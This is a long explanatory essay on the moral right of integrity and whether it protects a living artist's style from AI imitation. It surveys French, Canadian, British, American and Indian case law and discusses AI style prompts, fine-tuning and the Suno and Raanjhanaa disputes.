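# The moral right of integrity and AI imitation of living creators' styles

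## What are moral rights, and what is an artist's style?

The moral right of integrity is an author's right to object when somebody distorts their work in a way that harms their honour or reputation. International copyright law has recognised this right since 1928, and it applies to particular works, such as a mural, a novel or a film. Generative AI systems, which produce pictures, text or music on request, raise a problem that falls just outside it. Suppose a user asks one of these systems for a forest scene in the style of a living illustrator whose children's books most parents would recognise at a glance. Another user asks for a racist cartoon in the same style. Neither picture copies anything the illustrator has drawn. The question is whether the second request does something different in kind to the illustrator, or differs only in having a more offensive subject.

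The racist cartoon isn't the clearest test, since people have good reason to object to one whoever's style it borrows. A milder case separates the issues better. Suppose the illustrator campaigns against fur farming, and a fur traders' association wants a cheerful leaflet drawn in her style. The leaflet is lawful, and a commercial artist could draw one in another style without wronging anybody. If she has a complaint, it is only that her style is used for that message. Whether the right of integrity is a good model for such a complaint depends on what the right contains and what a style is.

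### Economic rights and moral rights

In most countries an author's rights in a work have two parts. Economic rights let the author earn money by controlling who copies, performs, broadcasts or adapts the work, and the author can sell them. Moral rights protect the author's personal bond with the work. The term translates the French *droit moral*, and Rigamonti's *Deconstructing Moral Rights* (2006) calls it a misnomer because these rights are contrasted with economic rights and have nothing to do with immorality. The usual justification for moral rights is that a work reflects its creator's personality. The 1978 *Guide to the Berne Convention*, published by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that administers the main copyright treaties, gives this justification and links economic rights to "the author's need to keep body and soul together".

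Scholars usually count four moral rights. The right of disclosure lets the author decide whether and when to make the work public. The right of attribution lets the author be named, stay anonymous, or keep their name off something they did not make. The right of integrity lets the author object to changes in the work. The right of withdrawal lets the author take a work back after publication. French law has all four but sets conditions on withdrawal. According to the English translation of the French Intellectual Property Code published by WIPO, the author must first compensate whoever bought the rights, and an author who later wants to publish after all must offer the work to that buyer first.

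An illustrator might sell every economic right in a picture book to a publisher, who could then reprint it, license it for pyjamas and keep the income. In France she could still insist on having her name on the cover, and object if the publisher redrew one of her characters as a racial caricature. She could not sign these rights away, because French moral rights are inalienable. They are also perpetual and pass to her heirs.

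### Article 6bis of the Berne Convention

The Berne Convention, a copyright treaty of 1886 that now has 182 parties, covers only attribution and integrity. Both stand in Article 6bis (*bis*, Latin for "twice", marks an article that drafters inserted later). In the English text on the website of WIPO, the article has these elements:

- The author holds the rights independently of the economic rights, and keeps them "even after the transfer of the said rights".
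- The author may claim authorship of the work.
- The author may object to any distortion, mutilation or other modification of the work, or to "other derogatory action in relation to" it.
- The objection needs treatment that "would be prejudicial to his honor or reputation". The wording is conditional, so on its face an author need not wait until the damage is done.
- After the author's death the rights last at least as long as the economic rights, with an exception for some countries. Each country settles its own remedies.

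Lawyers call an alteration or use that meets this test derogatory treatment. Prejudice is the hardest part of the test to meet. Courts in different countries apply that requirement differently, and not every country has it. The French code gives authors a right to respect for their name, authorship and work without mentioning honour, and mentions honour and reputation only for software, where the author's right is weaker. WIPO's *Guide* illustrates prejudice with a text that an adaptor gives "a slightly pornographic twist" to suit an audience. The *Guide* leaves the author to judge whether this ruined a serious writer's reputation or gave the work a flavour better suited to a later age. The example is fairly close to the fur leaflet, because the harm comes from what the adaptation makes the work convey, however skilfully it was made.

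The wording of Article 6bis is a compromise, and its history explains some of its gaps. Italy proposed the right at a conference in Rome in 1928. In *International Copyright Conference*, the New Zealand delegate, Raymond (1928), described a split between "the Latin and Anglo-Saxon mentality". The British countries were unenthusiastic, and the Italians tried to persuade them by pointing out that the common law already protected authors in other ways. A small sub-committee then found a formula, largely through the work of the Australian delegate, Sir Harrison Moore, and a Foreign Office lawyer named Becket. Raymond assured the New Zealand government that the result did not prejudice the country, which was broadly true because the 1928 text let each state set the conditions for exercising the rights. Delegates also considered adding the right of disclosure but dropped it because some national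 laws recognised it expressly and others left it to the courts.

The 1928 text covered only distortion, mutilation and other modification. Delegates in Brussels added "other derogatory action" twenty years later. The rapporteur, Plaisant (1948), explained in *General Report on the Work of the Brussels Diplomatic Conference* that an author needs protection as a writer and also in "the role that he plays on the literary stage". This is probably the nearest the drafters came to protecting a public persona, but in the same sentence Plaisant limited the new words to actions liable to harm the person *through distortion of his work*. A third conference, in Stockholm in 1967, made protection after death an obligation, with an exception as a concession to countries of the English legal tradition. Those countries relied heavily on defamation law, under which a claim normally ends when the person defamed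 dies.

Nearly every country accepts the right on paper, but enforcement is more limited. The World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, includes most of the Berne Convention but excludes Article 6bis from the organisation's system for settling disputes, as Rigamonti explains. The United States joined the Convention only in 1989. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Study on the Moral Rights of Attribution and Integrity* (2017), the country at first relied on a patchwork of existing state and federal laws to meet its obligations, and the moral rights statute that Congress passed in 1990 covers only works of visual art.

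### Why copyright leaves manner free

Article 6bis refers throughout to "the work", but the illustrator's complaint about the fur leaflet does not concern any particular work of hers. Copyright protects a particular expression and leaves the ideas and methods behind it free for everyone. TRIPS states this basic rule in the paragraph right after the one on moral rights. Under it, anyone may draw foxes in moonlit birch woods with a wobbly ink line and three shades of green, as long as they don't copy the fox on page twelve of her book.

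Copyright leaves an artist's manner free for others to use. Knowing Machines' *Is GenAI allowed to produce outputs “in the style of” a human artist?*, an explainer from a research project on AI training data, gives the short answer "Probably yes". Its reason is that copyright covers specific works of art, not general styles, methods or genres.

There are decent reasons to draw the line there. Artists learn by adopting other people's ways of working, and schools and genres consist of shared styles. Copyright also lasts a long time. The Convention's minimum term is the author's life plus fifty years, so if Monet had owned broken brushwork and coloured shadows, his heirs could have licensed those techniques until the end of 1976. Proof would be difficult too. A court can compare two pictures, but to compare a picture with a style it must first decide which features make up the style, and the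 claimant would have every incentive to define it broadly. The U.S. Copyright Office considered new protection for artistic style in 2024 and rejected it. Copyright Agency's *US Copyright Office recommends new right to protect against ‘deepfakes’* quotes the Office's reference to "policy reasons not to extend property-like rights to style".

The difference between imitating a style and copying a work is one of degree, though. A drawing that repeats enough of the illustrator's choices, such as the same fox in the same scarf in the same clearing, starts to copy a work.

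### What a style consists of

A creator's style is the set of recurring features by which people recognise their work, apart from any single work. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) borrows a division for visual art in which content is the objects and concepts in a piece, and style is how the artist expresses them. In pictures, the features of style include line, palette, brushwork, lighting and composition. In prose, they include sentence length, vocabulary, punctuation and the narrator's distance from events. Cormac McCarthy's novels omit quotation marks and string clauses together with "and", and a reader who knows them needs perhaps a paragraph to spot an imitation. A composer's style lies in harmony, rhythm, instrumentation and phrasing, as in Philip Glass's repeated arpeggios over slowly changing chords. A singer's voice is a harder case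 because it is partly style and partly the sound of one person's body. The Copyright Office recommended a new federal right against unauthorised AI replicas of a voice in the same report in which it turned down protection for style.

Content and style can be hard to separate, because some creators are recognisable largely by what they depict. If all of the illustrator's books show animals in human clothes living in hollow trees, it is hard to tell whether the trees belong to her subject or to her style, and a request for "her manner" will probably produce the trees too. Philosophers also dispute whether a style is only a list of features or something more personal. For practical purposes, a feature belongs to a creator's style if it helps people who know the work to think of that creator.

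A generative model learns such features in training, when developers adjust its internal parameters to fit the patterns in a very large number of works. An artist's name in a caption thus becomes tied to whatever her pictures have in common. A user can also supply the style directly by pasting in samples. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel et al., 2026) identifies training data and this input context as the two ways data shapes what a language model does. A refusal is a reply that declines the request, either because developers trained the model to decline such requests or because a separate filter stopped this one.

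### Influence, imitation, distortion and forgery

People use "copying a style" to mean at least four different things. The mildest is stylistic influence, where someone uses features learned from a creator without trying to make the result recognisable as that creator's work. Van Gogh, for example, collected Japanese woodblock prints and took flat colour and strong outlines from them, but people don't mistake his orchards for Hiroshige's. Nearly all art contains such influence.

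An imitation of a style is meant to be recognisable. Groothaert, in *Unpacking the US Copyright Office's Third Report on Generative AI*, asked the image generator DALL-E 3 for a view of the sea in the style of Van Gogh, and the result had the swirling skies, bold brushstrokes and bright colour contrasts of *The Starry Night*. This is a named-style request, meaning one that names the creator whose style the output should imitate. The forest scene at the start is another. Imitation can be affectionate, lazy or commercially damaging without misrepresenting the person imitated.

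Distortion of a style is imitation used to misrepresent or degrade the creator, for example by using their style to convey a message they reject. The racist cartoon is a clear example. It depends on recognition even more than the forest scene does, because if no viewer thinks of the illustrator, the cartoon is still racist but does not affect her in particular. The distortion does not depend on deceiving anyone about who drew the cartoon. Captioning it "made with AI, in the style of" followed by her name would strengthen the association.

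A forgery, by contrast, is defined entirely by a false claim about who made it. In the 1930s Han van Meegeren painted a *Supper at Emmaus* and passed it off as a lost Vermeer, and a Rotterdam museum hung it. To modern eyes it looks rather little like a Vermeer, but it was a forgery because he lied about who painted it. The law has a broader term, false attribution, for presenting a person as the author of something they did not make. WIPO's *Guide* places this wrong under the right of attribution, which means nobody may "filch the name of another" by adding it to a work that person never created. An honest label cures a forgery, but it would not help the illustrator whose style is used to sell fur, unless her only worry was that people might think she drew the leaflet.

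Forgery and distortion can occur together, as when someone posts the racist cartoon with her signature in the corner. Distortion is harder to separate from parody, which evokes a work in order to mock or joke. A satirist who thinks the illustrator is a hypocrite might draw her woodland animals in mink coats, and the drawing could look almost identical to the fur traders' leaflet. Distortion, as defined here, depends on the maker's purpose in using the manner, so one of two identical pictures can be a distortion while the other is not.

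## What must an artist show to win an integrity claim?

In an integrity claim, judges look for an author, a particular work, something that happened to the work, and harm to the author's honour or reputation. They seldom ask what the defendant was trying to achieve, although purpose is all that separates the satirist's drawing from the fur traders' leaflet. They disagree mostly about the harm, because Article 6bis does not specify whose opinion decides it. If a cartoonist feels humiliated by a change that hardly anybody else notices, a French court would normally take his word for it, a Canadian court would ask whether his feeling was reasonable, and an English court would want evidence that the change lowered him in other people's eyes.

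### France: the author's own judgement

France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, held in 2006 that any modification of a work infringes the author's right, however small it is. *Le droit moral de l'auteur*, a French university course by Daverat, follows the dispute through six rulings. Didier Barbelivien and Gilbert Montagné wrote a love song, "On va s'aimer", and their publishing contract allowed the publisher to use it in advertising and make whatever changes that required. They sued after a restaurant company ran a campaign to the same tune with new words, "On va fluncher". The Paris Court of Appeal rejected their claim in 2000 because they had agreed to changes, but the Cour de cassation quashed that decision in 2003. The Paris judges who reheard the case required proof of harm, and the high court overruled them in its 2006 decision.

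The publisher lost its final appeal in the Cour de cassation's *Cass. Civ. 2 avril 2009 n°08 10194* (2009). The court held that an author cannot give a buyer, in advance and in general terms, the sole power to judge which uses and changes are acceptable. Barbelivien and Montagné therefore won by showing that somebody had changed the words, and they did not have to prove that the change had harmed their reputation.

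French judges also hesitate to ask whether an author has a good reason for objecting. In a 1984 dispute over an architect's plans, a lower court set the damages partly according to who was to blame for a broken contract. The Cour de cassation held that judges could not weigh whether the author's use of the moral right was legitimate. Daverat thinks "discretionary" may be too strong a word for the right but calls it singularly absolutist. After a charity sold a refrigerator that the painter Bernard Buffet had decorated with six panels, he could stop the buyer from taking it apart to sell the panels one by one. In 2023 the heir of the singer Charles Trenet stopped the sale of music boxes because they drastically simplified his tunes.

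The rule is less strict in practice than the 2006 wording suggests. In June 2024 the Cour de cassation found nothing wrong with a documentary that cut off the end of a melodic phrase in a piece of music and added reverberation and sound effects. That is hard to reconcile with a rule against every modification, and it probably means that courts allow the ordinary editing involved in setting music to film.

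The best-known French case concerns *The Asphalt Jungle*, which John Huston shot in black and white in 1950. Turner Entertainment, which had acquired the MGM film library, made a colourised version and licensed it to the French channel La Cinq. Huston, who died in 1987, had detested colourisation. Caslon's *Moral Rights Cases*, an Australian list of rulings, quotes him: "it's like pouring 40 tablespoons of sugar water over a roast". In June 1988 his children and Ben Maddow, who wrote the screenplay with him, asked a Paris court to stop the broadcast. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The uncolorized truth*, La Cinq had offered to show the black-and-white version later the same evening and to host a debate on colourisation. The court stopped the broadcast even though viewers would have known they were watching an altered version.

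The interim judge did not decide whether colour injured the film. He found that this was a serious difficulty for a full hearing, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale. The heirs won that hearing too, in November 1988. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the court held that the artistic rights belonged to MGM and Huston, not to Turner, which owned the film. In 1989 an appeal court reversed the decision by applying American law, under which the studio counts as the author of a film that its employees make. The Cour de cassation overturned the appeal court's ruling in 1991.

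*Authors and Exploitations in International Private Law* explains that the central question in the 1991 judgment was whether Huston counted as an author, since only an author has moral rights to pass on. The court held that in France he did, whatever he had signed in the United States. It did not decide that colourising a film distorts it, though people often cite the judgment as proof of that. The question of harm went back to a court in Versailles, which in 1994 treated black and white as the director's deliberate choice and found for the heirs. Caslon puts the damages at 600,000 francs.

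### Canada: a judgement "reasonably arrived at"

In 1979 the Canadian artist Michael Snow accepted a commission for a sculpture in the Eaton Centre, a shopping complex in Toronto. *Flight Stop* consists of 60 geese in flight, and he supervised as workers hung them from the ceiling. Before Christmas 1982, without asking Snow, the centre tied red ribbons round the geese's necks and put a ribboned goose on its posters, shopping bags and banners. According to an account by CIPIL, an intellectual property research centre in Cambridge, the management thought him inflexible and unduly sensitive, and the managing director believed she had a mandate to exploit the sculpture for the centre's retail business.

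Snow complained that the ribbons made a naturalistic composition look ridiculous, like "dangling earrings from the Venus de Milo". Three art experts supported him and thought the decoration turned the work into sentimental kitsch. A well-known artist testified for the centre that the result was a "joyful Christmas statement" and that he thought no less of Snow.

When O'Brien (1982) decided *Snow v. The Eaton Centre Ltd. et al*, no Canadian court had interpreted the relevant section. He held that prejudice to honour or reputation involves a subjective judgement by the author, which a court should accept "so long as it is reasonably arrived at". He therefore did not have to decide which of the experts was right about the ribbons on Snow's sculpted geese. Snow believed that the ribbons harmed him, and O'Brien found this belief reasonable because other respected artists shared it. He ordered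 the ribbons removed.

The centre had asked the judge to treat the claim like one for libel, but O'Brien refused because he thought the section gave authors more protection than libel law did. A libel claimant has to point to a false and damaging statement about himself, and putting a ribbon on a goose makes no statement about Michael Snow. Snow did not try to stop the rest of the advertising campaign, so the judge never had to consider the goose on the shopping bags.

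Later Canadian courts have applied a partly objective test, so an author's sincere sense of harm may not be enough. A school anthology printed a long extract from one of the novelist Doric Germain's books with subplots missing and passages out of order. In 1995 the Federal Court accepted that he was upset but rejected his integrity claim because he could not show that colleagues, critics or readers thought worse of him. For paintings, sculptures and engravings, Canadian law has presumed prejudice since 1988 whenever somebody distorts, mutilates or modifies the work, so Snow would no longer need his three experts.

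Canada also differs from France over what an author can sign away. The Canadian text printed by the law firm ROBIC (2017) forbids authors to transfer their moral rights but lets them waive the rights in whole or in part. Selling the copyright doesn't count as a waiver. Barbelivien and Montagné would have had a much weaker case in Canada if their contract had included a waiver.

### The United Kingdom: harm in other people's eyes

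Bill Tidy, a British cartoonist, drew a set of dinosaur cartoons for display at the Natural History Museum in London. The museum later printed them in a book, shrinking them from roughly A3 size to a few centimetres across. Tidy argued that the reduction destroyed their impact, made the captions hard to read, and would lead readers to assume he had not bothered to redraw them for the page. In 1995 he asked the High Court for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

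Mr Justice Rattee refused summary judgment because he had only Tidy's own opinion. Before accepting it, he would have to be satisfied that Tidy held it reasonably. That required an objective test, which he was not willing to apply without hearing witnesses. The reported decision goes no further, so it leaves Tidy's claim undecided.

This is closer to the Canadian approach than it may seem. Both judges asked whether the artist's view was reasonable, and the main difference was that Snow had three experts supporting him while Tidy had only his own opinion. A clearer break came eight years later, in an English case where a record company objected but the author said nothing.

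Warner put Andrew Alcee's dance track "Burnin" on a compilation album with another group rapping over the whole of it. In *Confetti Records (a firm) & Ors v Warner Music UK Ltd* (Lewison, 2003), the label Confetti Records sued, mainly over whether it had granted Warner a licence. It also claimed derogatory treatment because the rap referred to violence and drugs. The parties could not agree on the words, even at half speed. The judge thought that words so hard to make out were unlikely to damage anyone, and that the meaning of the slang would in any case need an expert to prove it.

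The ruling matters mainly for its reading of section 80 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, under which a treatment is derogatory if it distorts or mutilates the work "or is otherwise prejudicial" to the author's honour or reputation. Confetti's barrister argued that distortion was enough, since the words about honour come after the "or". Lewison disagreed. He reasoned that Parliament had meant to carry out Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, where the requirement of prejudice covers every kind of change, and that the word "otherwise" supported this reading. In England, then, a distortion gives the author no claim unless it also harms the author's honour or reputation.

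Confetti had no evidence of prejudice to Alcee's honour or reputation. The label could not rely on its own honour, because the section protects the author and Alcee was the only author. He had not complained about the rap in his witness statement, and the judge declined to infer prejudice. The judge added that the track sounded as if Alcee had designed it to go under a rap, and that Confetti had dressed its own group as 1930s gangsters in the video. Under this test, other people's offence does not establish prejudice when the artist has not objected. That creates a difficulty for any AI provider that would have to decide about a request before the artist has heard of it.

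### When nobody changes the work

Every case so far involves a physical change to the work, even if only an added ribbon. The complaint about the fur leaflet is different because the artist objects to the message her style is used to convey. The closest legal parallel is a case in which someone leaves a work unaltered but places it in a context its author hates.

In 1948 Twentieth Century-Fox released *The Iron Curtain*, a film about Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk in Ottawa who defected with evidence of a spy ring. The soundtrack used music by Dmitri Shostakovich, Sergei Prokofiev, Aram Khachaturian and Nikolai Myaskovsky, and the credits named them. The four composers sued in New York, objecting that Fox was using their music and names to attack their own country. They did not allege that Fox had altered the music.

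The composers lost. Their music was out of copyright in the United States, so the court reasoned that audiences would not take its use as a sign that the composers approved. The judge doubted whether American law recognised a moral right at all. He also saw a practical difficulty in a claim without any distortion, because the law did not establish whether a court should apply a standard of good taste, artistic merit, politics or morality.

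A French music publisher, Le Chant du Monde, brought the same complaint in Paris. In 1953 the Paris Court of Appeal found that the film had caused the composers moral damage and upheld its seizure. The cases differed somewhat, since copyright still protected the music in France and Fox had used it without permission. Still, the French judges readily accepted that the film's politics injured the composers, whereas the New York judge had found no workable test for such an injury.

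It is harder to say whose judgement the French court was respecting. In February 1948 the Soviet Communist Party had publicly condemned all four composers for writing decadent music. In that position, they were not free to approve of an anti-Soviet film or to keep quiet about one. A test that relies on the author's word works less well when the author cannot speak freely.

French courts have gone on hearing claims of this kind, which Daverat groups under harm to the spirit of the work. They have not been consistent:

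- In 1991 a descendant of the composer Jules Massenet stopped an advertisement that used the *Méditation* from his opera *Thaïs*. The court held that the music was religious in inspiration and that selling a product with it ran against its purpose.
- In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found for the rock group Astonvilla, whose song a television trailer had used without permission. One reason was that the trailer promoted political and philosophical positions contrary to the musicians' own.
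- The same court found no harm, later in 2021, in an equestrian show that used songs by Tom Waits. The show did not clash with the world of the songs.
- In 2023 a Paris court rejected a composer's complaint that the series *Narcos: Mexico* had played a romantic piece, dedicated to his daughter, over a violent murder. In 2025 the Court of Appeal held that romantic music over a violent scene did misrepresent the work, quite possibly in the same dispute.

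The Astonvilla ruling is the closest to the fur leaflet, because the court compared the message with what the musicians believed. Such a claim depends heavily on knowing those beliefs. A court can ask a living band's members what they stand for, but with Massenet the judges had to accept a descendant's account of the piece. Daverat points out that it had long since become a popular classic with no religious associations for most listeners, and he objects that the moral right in that case fixed the way the public could hear the music.

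Freedom of expression also limits integrity claims. In 2010 the director Dmitri Tcherniakov staged Francis Poulenc's opera *Dialogues des Carmélites* in Munich and changed the ending. In the original, the nuns go singing to the scaffold one by one. In his version, their companion Blanche pulls them out of a smoke-filled hut, goes back in alone, and dies when it explodes. The heirs of Poulenc and of Georges Bernanos, whose text the opera uses, won in Paris in 2015, and the court banned a DVD of the production. The Cour de cassation quashed the ruling in 2017. It noted that the dialogue and music were intact and said the lower court should have explained why a ban struck a fair balance between the authors' rights and the director's creative freedom. The heirs finally lost in 2018. European judges have weighed similar interests in parody cases, including the 2014 *Deckmyn* case about an altered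 comic-book cover.

Since 1988, Canada's statute has let authors object when somebody uses their work "in association with a product, service, cause or institution" in a way that prejudices their honour or reputation. This would cover the fur traders if they printed one of the illustrator's existing foxes on their leaflet. In Britain, however, section 80 applies only to a "treatment", defined as an addition, deletion, alteration or adaptation, so an untouched picture in a hateful pamphlet probably falls outside it.

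### The United States

American authors have mostly had to bring their complaints under other kinds of law. Ginsburg (2016) points out in *The Most Moral of Rights* that US copyright has never even included a general right to be recognised as the author of one's work.

In 1976 the comedy group Monty Python won what amounted to an integrity claim against the ABC network. The BBC had licensed three of their half-hour programmes for American television, and ABC broadcast them as a 90-minute special. It cut about 24 minutes, partly to fit in advertisements and partly to remove material it thought offensive. In *Gilliam v American Broadcasting Companies* a federal appeals court barred ABC from broadcasting the edited programmes again. The judges acknowledged that American copyright law did not recognise moral rights. They relied instead on the group's copyright in the scripts, since ABC's licence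 probably did not permit such heavy editing, and on a federal law against misdescribing goods. The broadcast presented a mangled version as Monty Python's own work, which is close to false attribution.

The majority also doubted that a brief on-screen notice from ABC would undo the impression the broadcast made, particularly on viewers who could not compare it with the original. One judge disagreed and thought a clear disclaimer would be enough to answer the misdescription claim. If the harm is deception, his view seems right in principle, and the only dispute is whether viewers read disclaimers.

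David Wojnarowicz brought the case closest to the racist cartoon. He made layered collages and photographs, often about the AIDS epidemic, and some of them included small sexual images. In 1990 the American Family Association, a conservative Christian group, was campaigning against public funding of art. It cut 14 details, nearly all of them sexual, from the catalogue of a federally funded Wojnarowicz exhibition and printed them in a pamphlet that presented them as his "works of art". It sent thousands of copies to members of Congress, church leaders, radio stations and newspapers.

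Wojnarowicz lost his libel claim, and he lost his copyright claim because the pamphlet was fair use for criticism. He won under a 1983 New York statute on artists' authorship rights, which prohibited anyone from knowingly publishing an altered reproduction of an artist's work as the artist's own if damage to the artist's reputation was reasonably likely. The association argued that it had not touched the originals, but the judge held that the statute covered reproductions and that cropping a complicated work down to a sexual detail altered it. A museum expert testified that readers would think Wojnarowicz made little more than pornography. The judge ordered the association to stop distributing the pamphlet and to send out a correction. He awarded one dollar in damages because Wojnarowicz could not prove that he had lost a sale or an exhibition.

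Here, unlike in the Canadian and English cases, the defendants were hostile to the artist and wanted the public to think badly of him. But hostility alone would not have won him the case. The association was free to call his art obscene, and could probably have printed whole works to make the point. It lost because it misrepresented his work.

Later in 1990 Congress passed the Visual Artists Rights Act (VARA), which gives an artist the right to prevent "any intentional distortion, mutilation, or other modification" of a work that would be prejudicial to the artist's honour or reputation. On its natural reading, "intentional" describes the act of changing the work and doesn't require malice. A landlord who repaints part of a mural because he prefers blue has modified it intentionally, even if he admires the artist, while someone who knocks a sculpture over by accident has not. The Eaton Centre's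 ribbons were intentional in this sense, though nobody there meant Snow any harm. The statute therefore doesn't capture what makes the racist cartoon objectionable, which is the wish to use the artist's manner against her.

VARA also covers only paintings, drawings, prints and sculptures that exist in a single copy or in a signed and numbered edition of no more than 200, and photographs made for exhibition and limited in the same way. It excludes books, posters, magazines, films, advertising, applied art, electronic publications and anything an employee makes as part of the job. The right lasts for the artist's life, and the artist can waive it in writing. Reproductions in the excluded media do not infringe it, so VARA would not have helped Wojnarowicz against the pamphlet, Tidy against the book or Huston against Turner. Snow's geese would qualify, but he would have had to overcome an exception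 for changes that result from how an owner presents a work to the public.

Under VARA, reputation depends largely on what informed people think. In 1994 a federal judge in New York, ruling on a sculptural installation in a warehouse lobby in Queens, asked whether the owner's planned changes would damage the sculptors' good name, public esteem or standing in the artistic community. Relying on expert witnesses, he found that they would. The sculptors still lost on appeal because the higher court decided they had been employees.

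Bambauer and Woods (2024), in *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights*, think American law will continue to resist moral rights, and predict that bills to give performers such rights over AI imitations will fail. A fair amount of history supports their view. In 1988 Congress required labels on altered versions of certain classic films, including colourised ones, but repealed the rule four years later. In 2005 it permitted technology that censors films for home viewing, over the directors' objections. In 2003 the Supreme Court, in *Dastar v Twentieth Century Fox*, sharply limited creators' ability to enforce credit for a work through the law against misdescribing goods, which weakened part of the reasoning in *Gilliam*.

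Economic rights can sometimes protect a work from distortion too. Bambauer and Woods give the example of a Texas church that staged the musical *Hamilton* in 2022 without a licence and added Christian themes and anti-gay remarks to the script. Its author, Lin-Manuel Miranda, used ordinary copyright to get damages, an end to the performances and a written apology. His complaint was essentially that the church had used his work to preach something he rejects. He had a remedy because the church used his script and songs, and he had the right to control adaptations of them.

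In the table below, "public misled" means that people would think the altered version is the author's own or that the author approved of the use.

| Case | Was the work altered? | Was the context hostile? | Was the public misled? | Who judges the harm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "On va fluncher" (France, 2000–2009) | Yes, new words | No, a restaurant advertisement | Not an issue | The authors | Authors won |
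| Huston v Turner (France, 1988–1994) | Yes, colour added | No | No, the channel offered both versions | The director, through his heirs | Heirs won |
| Snow v Eaton Centre (Canada, 1982) | Yes, ribbons added | No, a Christmas display | Not an issue | The artist, if his view is reasonable | Artist won |
| Tidy v Natural History Museum (UK, 1995) | Yes, much reduced in size | No | Tidy feared that readers would think him careless | The judge, on evidence from others | No ruling without a trial |
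| Confetti v Warner (UK, 2003) | Yes, rap laid over it | Alleged, but not proved | Not an issue | The judge, on evidence about the author's reputation | Claim failed |
| Shostakovich v Fox (New York, 1948) | No | Yes, an anti-Soviet film | No, in the court's view | Nobody, for want of a standard | Composers lost |
| The same film in Paris (1953) | No | Yes | Not decisive | The court, from the composers' position | Publisher won |
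| Astonvilla (France, 2021) | Yes, an extract used | Yes, opposed to the group's views | Not decisive | The court, from the musicians' own beliefs | Group won |
| Gilliam v ABC (US, 1976) | Yes, heavily cut | No | Yes | The judges | Further broadcasts barred |
| Wojnarowicz v American Family Association (US, 1990) | Yes, cropped in reproduction | Yes | Yes | The judge, with expert evidence | Artist won, with one dollar in damages |

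## Does the right of integrity protect a style, or only a work?

Under present law, the right of integrity protects works, and a style is not a work. The illustrator whose style is used to sell fur therefore has an integrity claim that fails before a judge considers her honour. Nobody has altered her books, and she never drew the fox on the leaflet. Michael Snow, by contrast, could point to ribbons on his sixty geese, and Monty Python to 24 minutes cut from three programmes. Some AI output does alter a work, though, and it is not always easy to tell when it does.

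### Why the claim needs a work

German law ties the right to a work, as Article 6bis and the British statute do. German authors can forbid a distortion or other impairment of their own work that endangers their intellectual or personal interests in it, according to the lecture notes in Universität Greifswald's *Immaterialgüterrecht* (2026).

There is also a practical reason for this. Judges assess harm by comparing a work with its altered version, or its old setting with its new one. Snow's experts could picture the geese without ribbons. A newly generated fox has no earlier state, so a judge could only ask whether the illustrator dislikes the picture or whether it makes people think less of her, and the second is a question for defamation law.

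She might reply that the leaflet mistreats her whole body of work. That argument would require a right in the body of work as a whole, and the German Federal Court of Justice refused to extend copyright that far in November 2023. Westkamp cites the ruling in *Borrowed Plumes*, an article on artists' interests in AI regulation.

A cleverer version of the argument concerns training. Chung (2025), in *‘Ghiblification’ and the Moral Wrongs of U.S. Copyright Law*, asks whether a model distorts the original pictures when it takes them apart and rebuilds their recognisable elements. She was writing just after users of OpenAI's image tools had posted large numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, Hayao Miyazaki's animation studio, and the White House had posted a deportation meme in the same style. Chung leaves the question open but expects American judges to find it difficult, since their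 cases mostly concern physical damage, such as somebody painting over a mural. Training probably doesn't distort the originals, because it leaves the films unchanged and a Ghibli-style family portrait usually contains no particular scene from them that could have been altered.

### When AI output does alter a work

The right of integrity applies most clearly when a user edits an existing work, for example by uploading a page of the illustrator's book and asking the system to put a swastika on the fox's scarf. Image models often redraw the whole picture to make one change, so the result may contain none of the original pixels, but this shouldn't be a defense. Wojnarowicz won his case over cropped reproductions even though his originals were undamaged. The user is the obvious person to hold responsible for the alteration because they supplied both the picture and the instruction, while the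 provider's responsibility is less clear.

A system can also reproduce a work that the user never uploaded. The best evidence comes from a case that the German collecting society GEMA brought over six hit songs against Suno, a company whose AI system generates songs. A Munich court ruled against Suno in July 2026. According to the judgment (LG München I, 2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in a song's original lyrics, its title and a few words of style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" for "Forever Young". They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. The court ordered Suno to stop reproducing reworkings of the songs like those its system had generated.

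GEMA's side entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", though only four times for "Mambo No. 5", and then chose the outputs that showed the copying most clearly. The prompts also included the full lyrics, which were a strong hint. The results therefore give little idea of how often an ordinary user would get an existing tune, but they do show that a prompt containing only a genre and lyrics can reproduce a particular work. Suno can still appeal.

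Small training sets make this more likely. Hobbyists can train a general image model further on a few pictures by one artist (fine-tuning) until it can imitate her style on request. The model goes over the same images many times, and nothing in them separates her style from her subjects. If her fox character wears a red scarf in eighteen of twenty training pictures, a request for a new fox will probably produce one wearing the scarf. The output may then contain her character as well as her style, which would give her a specific work on which to base an integrity claim.

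### A new ending for *Raanjhanaa*

Kundan, the hero of the 2013 Hindi film *Raanjhanaa*, dies at the end. On 1 August 2025 the producer, Eros International, re-released the film in cinemas under its Tamil title, *Ambikapathy*, with an AI-generated ending in which he survives. Some fans were delighted. Open's *Raanjhanaa’s AI re-release ignites debate over creative rights* quotes a post by one who wrote, "My Kundan is alive." SpicyIP's *Raanjhanaa on the Big Screen (Again)* (2025) reports that the director, Aanand L. Rai, called the change "artistic vandalism" and said that the film's soul "cannot be altered without its death".

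The film was clearly a work, and Eros had altered it, but Rai may not be its author. Section 57 of the Indian Copyright Act gives moral rights to authors, and the Act treats a film's producer, the person who takes the "initiative and responsibility" for making it, as its author. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, this severely limits a director's standing to bring a claim. SpicyIP reports that Eros relied on the same rule and on waivers of moral rights in its contracts.

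Eros also defended the new version by telling The Quint that it was "transparently labelled" and that the original remained untouched and easy to find. The French broadcaster La Cinq made much the same argument about *The Asphalt Jungle* and lost. A label answers a complaint that the public was misled, but Rai's complaint was that somebody had changed his film. He would have had a strong case in France, where the law treats directors as authors. In India the screenwriter may be better placed than the director, because a screenplay is a separate work with its own author, although a waiver could stop that claim too.

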